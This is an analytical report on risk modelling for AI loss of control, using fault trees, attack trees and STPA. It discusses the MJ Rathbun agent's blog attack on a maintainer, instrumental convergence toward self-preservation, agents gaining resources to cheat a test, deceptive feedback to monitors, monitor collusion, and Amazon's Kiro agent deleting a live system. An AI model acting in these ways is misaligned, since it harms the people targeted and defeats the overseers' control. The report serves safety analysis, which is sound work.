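Those records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence of autonomy. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, but these estimates fit the available evidence.

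Bollinger and colleagues say that the agent had instructions to get its code accepted, and that its response did not resemble what models of human attackers predict. The operator's account mentions no such instructions. The response was recognisably human, though, since people sometimes attack whoever rejected their work.

The agent's personality file made the attack easier to understand. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" if the agent was right, though it also included an instruction not to be unpleasant. An analyst who had read the file and knew the agent had a blog might well have listed a public attack as a possible response to rejection. But Shambaugh couldn't see the file until the operator published it. The agent also had permission to edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines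 had appeared.

The incident therefore shows that outsiders may lack the information they need to infer an AI's goals, and that the information may remain ambiguous even afterwards. It doesn't show that those goals are beyond human understanding. An agent that mainly wanted its code accepted would likely have put more pressure on reviewers, while one acting out a combative character might just as plausibly have argued and then apologized. An attack tree would need a different root in each case.

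### Aims that many goals share

One response is to build the tree around something that an AI would probably want whatever its final goal. The argument has four steps:

1. Some aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. Capable AI systems are therefore likely to pursue those aims.
3. Analysts can identify the main routes to them.
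4. Analysts can therefore put those aims at the root of a tree without knowing the final goal.

Omohundro made an early version of this case in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, he expected a rational system with almost any goal to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A system that has been shut down makes no further progress towards most goals. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives his list as self-preservation, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

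The four-leaf example already works this way, since computing resources that people cannot take back could help a system that wanted to make money, prove theorems or produce paperclips. Leaf M requires only that developers would reject the system's goal, without specifying that goal.

A small calculation shows why staying in operation might be useful for many goals. Suppose an AI assigns random values between 0 and 1 to ten possible outcomes. One outcome follows if people shut it down, and the AI can choose any of the other nine if it stays on. The outcome it values most will be among those nine 90 per cent of the time, so it will usually do better by staying on.

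The result depends on the AI being able to choose among the nine outcomes. If staying on led to one of them at random, the AI would prefer staying on to shutdown only about half the time. Developers also do not choose goals at random. If they successfully trained a system to value accepting shutdown, shutdown could be its preferred outcome.

### From a useful aim to a likely one

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people move too quickly from the claim that power is useful to the claim that an AI would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation could help with one of a system's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes.

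Thorstad accepts that training can produce bad goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But Thorstad considers such cases far too mild to suggest that an AI would disempower humanity, and expects broader training to make similar errors less likely. Thorstad also argues that language models understand moral limits. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research.

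That answer is weak evidence about behaviour, since a system can describe the right action and still do something else. The July 2026 incident is stronger evidence that systems will sometimes seek resources they were never given, even for a goal as limited as cheating on a test. But the agents made little effort to hide, so the incident better supports the claim that AI systems may pursue useful intermediate aims than the claim that they would do so at any cost.

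In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the argument on an imaginary agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later. Only preserving desires comes directly from Bostrom's list, although acquiring resources, which is also on the list, often gives an agent more choices. Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the prediction that superintelligence would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

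The result depends on how the desires are chosen. If how much an agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values a similar one, its desires are unlike most real goals. Someone who wants a thousand paperclips will usually be fairly pleased with 999. In reply to critics, Gallow agrees that the choice of desires is the right thing to challenge, but asks which distribution they would use instead, a question nobody can answer confidently for future AI systems.

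Even goal preservation is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that supporters of instrumental convergence first need to explain what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much without information about the agent's goals. For example, controlling a laboratory and controlling a bank would give an AI different kinds of power, and which it preferred might depend on its goals. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This makes it least informative about the early steps of a takeover, when defenders would have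 the best chance of intervening.

*The Veto Variable* defends the idea that AI systems have an incentive to preserve themselves, but accepts that this does not predict their behaviour. An incentive is enough to justify some defences. A developer can restrict access to computing without knowing why a system might want it, just as a bank can lock its vault without knowing what a thief would buy. But the argument does not give a probability for M, and the defences it suggests should still be compared with other uses of the money.

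A tree built around shared aims, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, also leaves out harms that don't depend on them. MJ Rathbun already had a blog and a GitHub account, so it could attack Shambaugh without gaining any resources. The Amazon Web Services agent that deleted a live system already had the permissions it used.

### Handing over decisions gradually

People could also lose control without any AI seeking it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that economies, cultures and states could each stop serving human preferences because of their internal incentives. A company might let AI set its prices because a competitor that did so was gaining customers. If other companies followed, people could end up with little influence over the economy even though every AI system was doing its assigned job.

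There may be no single moment when control passes from people to AI. Suppose an organisation hands over a tenth of its remaining human decisions every year, and its staff can no longer manage without AI once they make fewer than 30 per cent of the original decisions. They would still make 31 per cent after 11 years and 28 per cent after 12. The organisation would cross the threshold in the twelfth year, even though it handed over the same share of its remaining decisions that year as in every other.

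People may keep formal authority while this happens, so a chart of responsibilities could still show a person making each decision. Bollinger and colleagues found that as AI agents prove useful, operators check the agents' work less critically and gradually give them authority they never meant to transfer. The paper cites reports of officers approving the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds.

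The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases. Stix and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to tell when people lost control, but they exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is so uncertain. Their three grades therefore offer little guidance on how to define the top event for a gradual loss of control.

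Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the two kinds of loss and describes an example pathway for each:

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems with general abilities |
| Central event | The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
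| Outcome | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |
| Pattern of causes | Linear | Non-linear, with interactions among many systems |
| Where most precautions apply | Early, by stopping dangerous development | Later, by managing how society uses AI and meeting people's needs |

Chin prefers "risk pathway modelling" to "threat modelling" because the latter implies that someone is making a threat. The distinction is useful, but the description of the gradual pathway still runs in one direction: AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. It leaves out feedback, such as unemployed people losing the political influence they would need to change the policy.

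Chin compares gradual loss to the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion in value before prices rebounded, all within half an hour. Automated trading had taken years to spread, so the crash shows how slow changes can make a sudden failure possible. But because prices recovered quickly, it is a poor guide to a loss that people cannot reverse.

### Representing a loss with no attacker

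The standard tools can represent parts of gradual loss, but some fit much better than others:

| Tool | What the analyst has to supply | Use for gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | An attacker and a fixed order of stages | Very little |
| Attack tree | An attacker with a goal | Very little |
| Event tree | A first event | Can show what follows a shock, such as the failure of an AI service that people depend on |
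| Fault tree | A definite top event | Can show why people cannot resume a particular task at a particular time |
| Bayesian network | Causes linked by one-way arrows | Can include feedback if the analyst repeats the network for each period |
| Agent-based model | Rules for how people, companies and AI systems act | Can show how many separate decisions add up, if the rules are realistic |

"People lose control of society" is too vague to be the top event of a fault tree. A more specific event, such as "a hospital cannot schedule treatment without its AI system", might require both that no trained staff remain and that the hospital has no working backup. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* helps somewhat with the wording because it treats control as relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a hospital could lose control of its timetable while the government kept control of health policy.

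This tree would show why the hospital was stuck, but not how its managers decided to lay off the staff. An agent-based model could include the savings that persuaded them and the competitors they were copying. For non-linear risks like this, Chin recommends STPA, which examines control loops.

Gradual loss can also change the probabilities in a tree for sudden takeover. In the four-leaf example, suppose years of delegation give AI agents more permissions and leave people less able to work without them. This might raise the probability of leaf B (gaining control of computing inside the developer) from 0.05 to 0.2, and leaf C (people failing to reverse this in time) from 0.5 to 0.9. With M and A unchanged, the probability of the top event would rise more than fivefold, from 0.00345 to about 0.019, even though the AI would be no more likely to have a bad goal.

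## Losses in which no component fails

Most leaves in a fault tree are failures, such as a pump that doesn't start or a safeguard that doesn't work. But some accidents happen even though every part does what its designers specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors were so sensitive that unfolding the legs produced a false signal. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not meant to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's workload. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, and the lander crashed.

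In a less serious case, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. This was a sensible protection against theft, but it also disabled cars that customers took on ferries, because the ferries moved them with their engines off. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars.

*STPA Primer* uses the term "component interaction accidents" for losses in which no component fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that they are becoming more common as software makes systems more complex. Studying a system's parts separately works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Leveson's alternative theory treats safety as a control problem in which people and machines have to keep the whole system within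 safe limits, whether or not any part breaks.

Making parts more reliable or adding backups may not make a system safer. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

Decomposition can identify such causes, although Leveson and Thomas write that it cannot. An analyst can add the leaf "the software receives a landing signal in the air" to a fault tree, and the four-leaf example already includes a leaf, M, that is not a broken part. But someone has to think of the leaf first, and an analyst who asked how the lander's sensors and software might each fail could easily miss it.

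### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's theory, is a method for finding these interactions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For aircraft, a collision is a loss and flying too close together is a hazard. Mylius's analysis focuses on the loss of intellectual property and the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not send such data outside.

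In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2023) explains that a controller chooses commands based on its beliefs about the process it controls, and that feedback shapes those beliefs. On the Mars lander, false feedback led the controller to believe that the craft had landed, so it gave an unsafe command to shut down the engines.

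The third step is to work out how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which Mylius applies to the security team's command to shut the agent down:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The team does not shut the agent down during a leak |
| Unneeded | The team shuts it down when there is no leak |
| Badly timed | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
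| Of the wrong duration | The team keeps the agent shut down long after fixing the problem |

The second and fourth mistakes might seem harmless, but they would cost the company research time, which is another of the losses Mylius lists.

Finally, the analyst traces how each unsafe command could arise. A controller might give the wrong command because of bad feedback or a flawed rule, or it might give the right command that nobody carries out. Mylius suggests that the team might delay the shutdown because the company is racing a competitor and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. This delay could happen even if the monitoring worked and everyone did their job.

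### What the AI studies found

Mylius traces other unsafe commands to a mix of technical and human causes. In one scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is safe, which requires both a way for the agent to communicate with the auditor and an auditor who can be persuaded. In another, a software bug prevents the company from wiping the agent's memory between tasks. A fault tree would probably have included the bug, since it is an ordinary failure, but could more easily have missed the pressure to delay the shutdown.

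*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sorts causes of loss of control by where they arise in a control loop. In its basic loop, a human controller is in charge of a process that contains an AI. One entry describes an AI that has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. This is the same problem as leaf M, but the paper describes it from the human side, as a flaw in the controller's beliefs, because the people in charge have misjudged what they are controlling.

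They also list causes that would be hard to describe as a failed component. For instance, governments might disagree about which limits an AI service needs and never give its operator a clear rule. The operator could then follow every existing rule and still run an unsafe service.

The worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The analysis covers causes in four places: the controller, the means of carrying out its commands, the process that contains the agents, and the sensors that report back. A fault tree that started from "the agents malfunction" would cover only one of the four.

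In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to examine a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their main concern was people losing control of the company's own code and infrastructure. They found that a command to stop the agent could come too late because an alert was waiting in a queue or staff had to follow a slow approval procedure.

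Suppose a monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous behaviour and raises an alert after 30 minutes, as its designers intended. Staff always stop the agent within 15 minutes of an alert, but the agent needs only 20 minutes to do irreversible damage. A fault tree that listed only component failures would give a 1 per cent chance of not stopping the agent in time, but staff would be too late every time. Adding the leaf "the alert comes too late" would correct the tree, but an analyst would know to add it only after comparing the alert delay with the time the agent needs to do the damage.

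Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. The first checks a planned control structure for missing pieces. They applied it to AI companies' published safety frameworks and found a named authority that could expand an agent's deployment, but none that could reduce it. A company may have given someone that power without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

Analysts use the other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for harm that could build up through ordinary variation in people's work. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alerts that never detect a problem and review more code with the same number of people. Each change could be reasonable, but together they would weaken every safeguard. An engineer would recognise this as a common cause, though it has no single triggering event to put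 in a tree.

None of these three papers includes a fault tree of the system it analyses, so none directly tests what a fault tree would miss. Mylius compares STPA only with a sketch of a safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Barrett and colleagues do not compare their method with others. Carlucci and colleagues reject fault trees at the outset because, they argue, fault trees trace accidents to failed parts and need a clear triggering event.

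Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison in other industries, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. But Leveson helped create STPA, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it. A fairer test would give different methods to people with no stake in the result. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a similar test with 21 students, who analysed software for systems such as train doors. AI researchers could run the same kind of experiment with a coding agent as the system being analysed.

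### The Amazon outage

Both methods can be tried on the December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt a live system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions as those operators. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

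Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the outage and had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It denied the newspaper's report that a second incident had affected AWS.

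Both accounts fit the same fault tree:

```
A coding agent's change takes a live service offline
└─ AND
   ├─ The agent chooses to delete and rebuild the environment
   ├─ Its permissions allow this
   ├─ The engineer in charge does not stop it
   └─ No second engineer has to approve it
```

The tree's only minimal cut set contains all four leaves, so blocking any one of them would have prevented the outage. Narrower permissions would block the second leaf, and peer review would block the fourth. In the tree, the outage requires both the agent's choice and the permissions, so it is unhelpful to argue about whether the AI or the user was to blame.

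It is less clear whether any component failed. According to Amazon, someone had set the permissions wrongly, a failure that a fault tree could easily include. According to the newspaper, AWS intended the agent to have its operator's permissions.

In a control loop, the engineer controls the agent, which in turn controls the live system. The most important command is permission to change that system, and it could be unsafe in four ways:

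| How the permission could be unsafe | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent cannot make an urgent repair |
| Unneeded | The agent can delete a whole environment when its task doesn't require it |
| Badly timed | The agent starts before a second engineer has checked its plan |
| Of the wrong duration | The agent keeps the permission after finishing the task |

The second row fits Amazon's account and the third fits the newspaper's. Neither account suggests that the fourth happened, but a company trying to prevent another outage would have reason to check for it.

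Analysing the loop also means asking what the engineer believed. If the permissions were broader than expected, someone had a false belief about what the agent could do. The right feedback might have corrected it, such as showing the engineer a list of everything the agent was about to delete. An investigator would need to know whether Kiro asked for authorisation that day and what the engineer would have seen if it had, neither of which is in Amazon's statement.

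A reviewer's approval is itself a command that could be unsafe. Reviewers might approve changes too quickly if agents submitted far more of them. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that people who read an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to check that the two match instead of judging the code independently. The control loop shows how a second engineer could approve a harmful change while following the new rule, even though peer review seems to deal with the fourth leaf of the fault tree.

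Amazon's explanation of a later problem came closer to Leveson's view of accidents. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's shopping website and app had had a series of outages that March. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon still blamed a user for the error, but also the system for failing to contain the damage.

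### Lists without probabilities

STPA lists scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their findings unranked because the data needed to rank them were not public. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to, but a developer can't use this to rank two scenarios that lead to the same loss. For example, the persuaded auditor and the delayed shutdown could both end in stolen code.

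Mylius replies that numbers can mislead when there is little data and no precedent. In an example from the STPA handbook that supports this, a manufacturer calculated that an aircraft battery would vent gases once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A developer with a limited budget still has to judge likelihood, however. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat STPA as a way to build scenarios, which analysts should then combine with probability estimates.

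The results also depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. Mylius studied an agent working inside an AI company and lists 14 people, teams, programs and other entities. Carlucci and colleagues also studied such an agent, but use only three controllers for their STPA. Mylius gives one of the AI monitors a separate place in the diagram and notes that it might collude with the agent. An analyst using the simpler diagram would be more likely to overlook this possibility. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would reach different results, but argue that the method at least makes each judgement visible. Fault trees have a similar weakness, since one disputed gate in ASI-PATH could change the answer more than fivefold.

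### When the controlled process works against its controller

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft and spacecraft. The vibration in the Mars lander's legs produced a false signal by accident, but a misaligned AI might learn what its controllers look for and deliberately give them feedback that keeps them from intervening. A common remedy in STPA is to add feedback, but an additional report from the AI itself could give it another way to mislead people.

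Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this problem for FRAM, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The gradual weakening of safeguards that they describe can happen without a scheming agent, so this part of their analysis still holds, but it is of little use for understanding an agent that encouraged the process. Mylius allows for scheming but assumes that one of the monitors is too weak to scheme. If that assumption is wrong, several of the safeguards could fail together.

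Defenders of STPA point out that people in control loops can also deceive, and that engineers designed the method for systems that include people. Barrett and colleagues compare controlling a very capable AI to a chief executive controlling an organisation of thousands, which can do far more than its leader. They admit that an AI might deceive faster and on a larger scale, and leave open whether the method would work for superintelligence.

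They can also reply that STPA doesn't require an analyst to know whether a hazard would come from an accident or an attack. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the control structure and listing unsafe commands work the same way for security as for safety. A presentation published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, counts intentional losses as part of safety. STPA also has a security extension, STPA-Sec, and Thomas (2013) lists a workshop tutorial on it in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*.

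System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find weaknesses regardless of the agent's intent. For example, a shutdown command that comes too late is dangerous whether the agent is scheming or merely erratic. But a list of weaknesses doesn't show which one a strategic opponent would exploit, or what it would do after the developer fixed that one. To study those questions, an analyst could use the STPA scenarios as possible moves in a model where the attacker chooses its route.

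An AI might also be so capable that no arrangement of commands and feedback could control it. Barrett and colleagues argue that drawing the control structure could still be useful, because designers might see from it that nobody could control the system they were planning and that they should not build it.

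## What an incomplete decomposition can show

Fault trees, attack trees and STPA all produce a list of ways that people could lose control, and any such list may leave something out. An incomplete list can still show that a takeover is possible if it includes one route that would work, but to show that a takeover is unlikely, the analyst has to cover every route that could add much to the risk.

The same is true of a claim that a system cannot cause the top event. The claim holds only if every minimal cut set contains at least one leaf that the system cannot achieve. The four-leaf example has two cut sets, {M, A, C} and {M, B, C}, so a system that could not outlast people's response (C) could not cause the top event by either route. Otherwise, a developer relying on inability would have to show both that the system could not gain control of computing outside the developer (A) and that it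 could not do so inside the developer (B).

A and B together cover all computing, whether outside the developer or inside it, but an analyst estimating A still has to think of particular ways it could happen and may miss some. Suppose the analyst considered only break-ins, which gave 0.02, and forgot that the system might rent computing with money it had earned. If renting has an independent 0.2 chance of working, the true probability of A is 0.216, and that of the top event is 0.0128 instead of 0.00345. The catch-all leaves in ASI-PATH have the same weakness.

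Some omissions make the calculated risk too high. This happens when the analyst leaves out a condition under the AND gate, such as help the system would also need from an employee.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An analyst can allow for omissions without knowing what they are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability of a catastrophe is

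P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a tree gives a risk of 0.1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the analyst has missed something that would make it 10 per cent. The total is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.005 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. This is six times the tree's figure, and 84 per cent of it comes from outside the tree. Better estimates for the leaves would hardly help. If they lowered the tree's figure to 0.01 per cent, the total would still be 0.51 per cent, whereas halving the chance of an omission would bring it down to 0.35 per cent.

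The correction matters most for very low estimates. With the same assumptions about omissions, a calculated risk of 5 per cent would rise only to 5.25 per cent. An estimate that catastrophe was almost certain would fall after allowing for the possibility of a mistake.

Serious flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

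Flaws can also survive when the stakes are high and the experts are good. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A particle collider in the United States had been running for five years before two researchers found a gap in the argument that it could not destroy the Earth. The risk was still tiny in their corrected calculation, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

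Nobody can measure the 5 per cent or the 10 per cent for AI takeover, and Ord and colleagues accept that the risk given a flawed argument is the hardest term to estimate. The formula may be more useful for working out how sure a developer must be that its list of takeover routes is complete. If an omission would make the risk 10 per cent, a developer who claims that the total is below 0.1 per cent must be more than 99 per cent sure that nothing is missing. That much confidence would be hard to defend for any current list.

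A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can help. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once, and that if they did not, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. In the example above, if two independent arguments each had a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the total would fall to about 0.12 per cent. But arguments about an AI may share a weakness. A developer might argue that a system has good goals and that it lacks dangerous skills, yet base both claims on tests that the system could recognise.

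### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power provides a precedent in which analysts published estimates that could later be compared with an actual accident. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and written by its historian Tom Wellock, describes what happened. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. It commissioned a three-year, $3 million study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff. The team had limited data, but the executive summary presented its low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid the uncertainty.

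After heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melting was too high or too low. The study had handled common causes badly, which lowered the estimate, but had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised it. The reviewers were certain, however, that the stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small.

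They also considered whether the study had missed any accidents. They wrote that completeness in a mathematical sense was "conceptually impossible", so analysts should instead try to show that whatever they had left out would add little to the risk. They called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since the study, and some of the group concluded that unknown accidents would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Frank von Hippel, another member, doubted that anyone could be so confident about such a complex system. Operating experience could not show who was right, because several hundred reactor-years could rule out only core-melt rates far higher than the study's estimate.

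The NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and operators, misled by their instruments, switched off pumps the reactor needed. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although the study had ranked small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this ranking.

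The Reactor Safety Study identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but not the sequence of events. According to a 2016 NRC history, the study had looked at a different make of reactor and had not identified an accident in which operators switched off the pumps after misreading a meter. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, is therefore generous in calling the study prophetic.

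Some parts of the study's ranking were more reliable than others. The ranking of small leaks held up well, and the NRC could have acted on it without trusting the probabilities. But Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to risk as the study claimed. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already burned for seven hours in March 1975 and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables. Later studies gave much more attention to fires, earthquakes and floods.

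The absolute figures were more accurate than the critics had expected. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but a 1990 NRC study with 15 more years of data supports it, with results similar to the original study's and plants found to be somewhat safer. Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, later said that the original study's frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident.

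The precedent therefore only partly supports trusting rankings over probabilities. A ranking can be useful before there is enough data for a reliable total, but a missing category of causes can make both wrong. Suppose a developer of the system in the four-leaf example can either block every break-in the analyst listed or halve the chance that people respond too late. On the original tree, blocking the break-ins removes all the risk, so it ranks first. If the system can also rent computing power, blocking the break-ins cuts the true risk by only 22 per cent, while halving the chance of a late response still halves the risk.

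Reactor engineers also had decades to correct their estimates from experience with similar reactors. AI developers may replace a system within months, so the evidence about it can go out of date before anyone has collected much.

### Searching for missing routes

Analysts can at least search for routes more systematically. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, starts from a catalogue of an AI system's features instead of familiar scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe the catalogue's four categories: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (what the system's surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each feature, assessors ask what harm it could lead to, how it might combine with others and whether the system could do damage by being bad at something as well as by being good at it. They also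 work backward from each kind of harm to the features that would make it possible. They report risk bands with written reasons instead of a single probability.

This method could have caught the omission in the four-leaf example. An assessor who reached the affordance "can spend money" would ask what the system might buy, and rented computing power is an obvious answer. But the catalogue can be incomplete, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe their method as sampling the possible hazards. A careful sample makes a large omission less likely but doesn't rule it out.

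Comparing lists from separate teams would show roughly how many routes are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one team lists 20 routes, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are probably missing. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same routes, which is likely if they have read the same papers about AI risk.

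The 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current AI risk models are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. This holds only if a model does not overstate the risk from the scenarios it includes. No agreed test exists for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. The experts thought incomplete models could still help people compare precautions, especially if models built on different assumptions ranked the precautions in the same order. That agreement is reassuring only if the models don't all omit the same scenario.

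Another approach is to measure whether a system has the combination of traits that loss of control would require. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. It divides these into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, autonomy and deception, and measures them with 29 sets of tests. The overall score is an index rather than a probability. It is the product of the three factor scores, so it is high only when all three factors are present.

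Huang and colleagues then tested 13 AI models in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful aim and a separate AI monitor missed it. The overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios across models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, so capability alone did not explain the results.

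With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is consistent with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models came from the same Qwen family. More seriously, Huang and colleagues built every scenario by combining one aspect from each of their three factors, so no scenario depended on anything outside their list of 13 aspects. The experiment shows that simple tests of separate traits can predict what happens when those traits combine, but not whether the list contains the right aspects. For instance, the agent that deleted a live system at Amazon Web Services may have had no misaligned motive and evaded no monitor.

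### Safety cases and company risk reports

AI companies increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In one common type, the inability argument, the company argues that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Touzet and colleagues stress that safety cases don't aim to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is, so they can't replace a risk model. Even so, an inability argument can be no stronger than the list of cut sets it relies on.

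It also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but its successors did so in every completed run. Once a model passes nearly all of a developer's tests, those tests can no longer show that anything is beyond it. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report.

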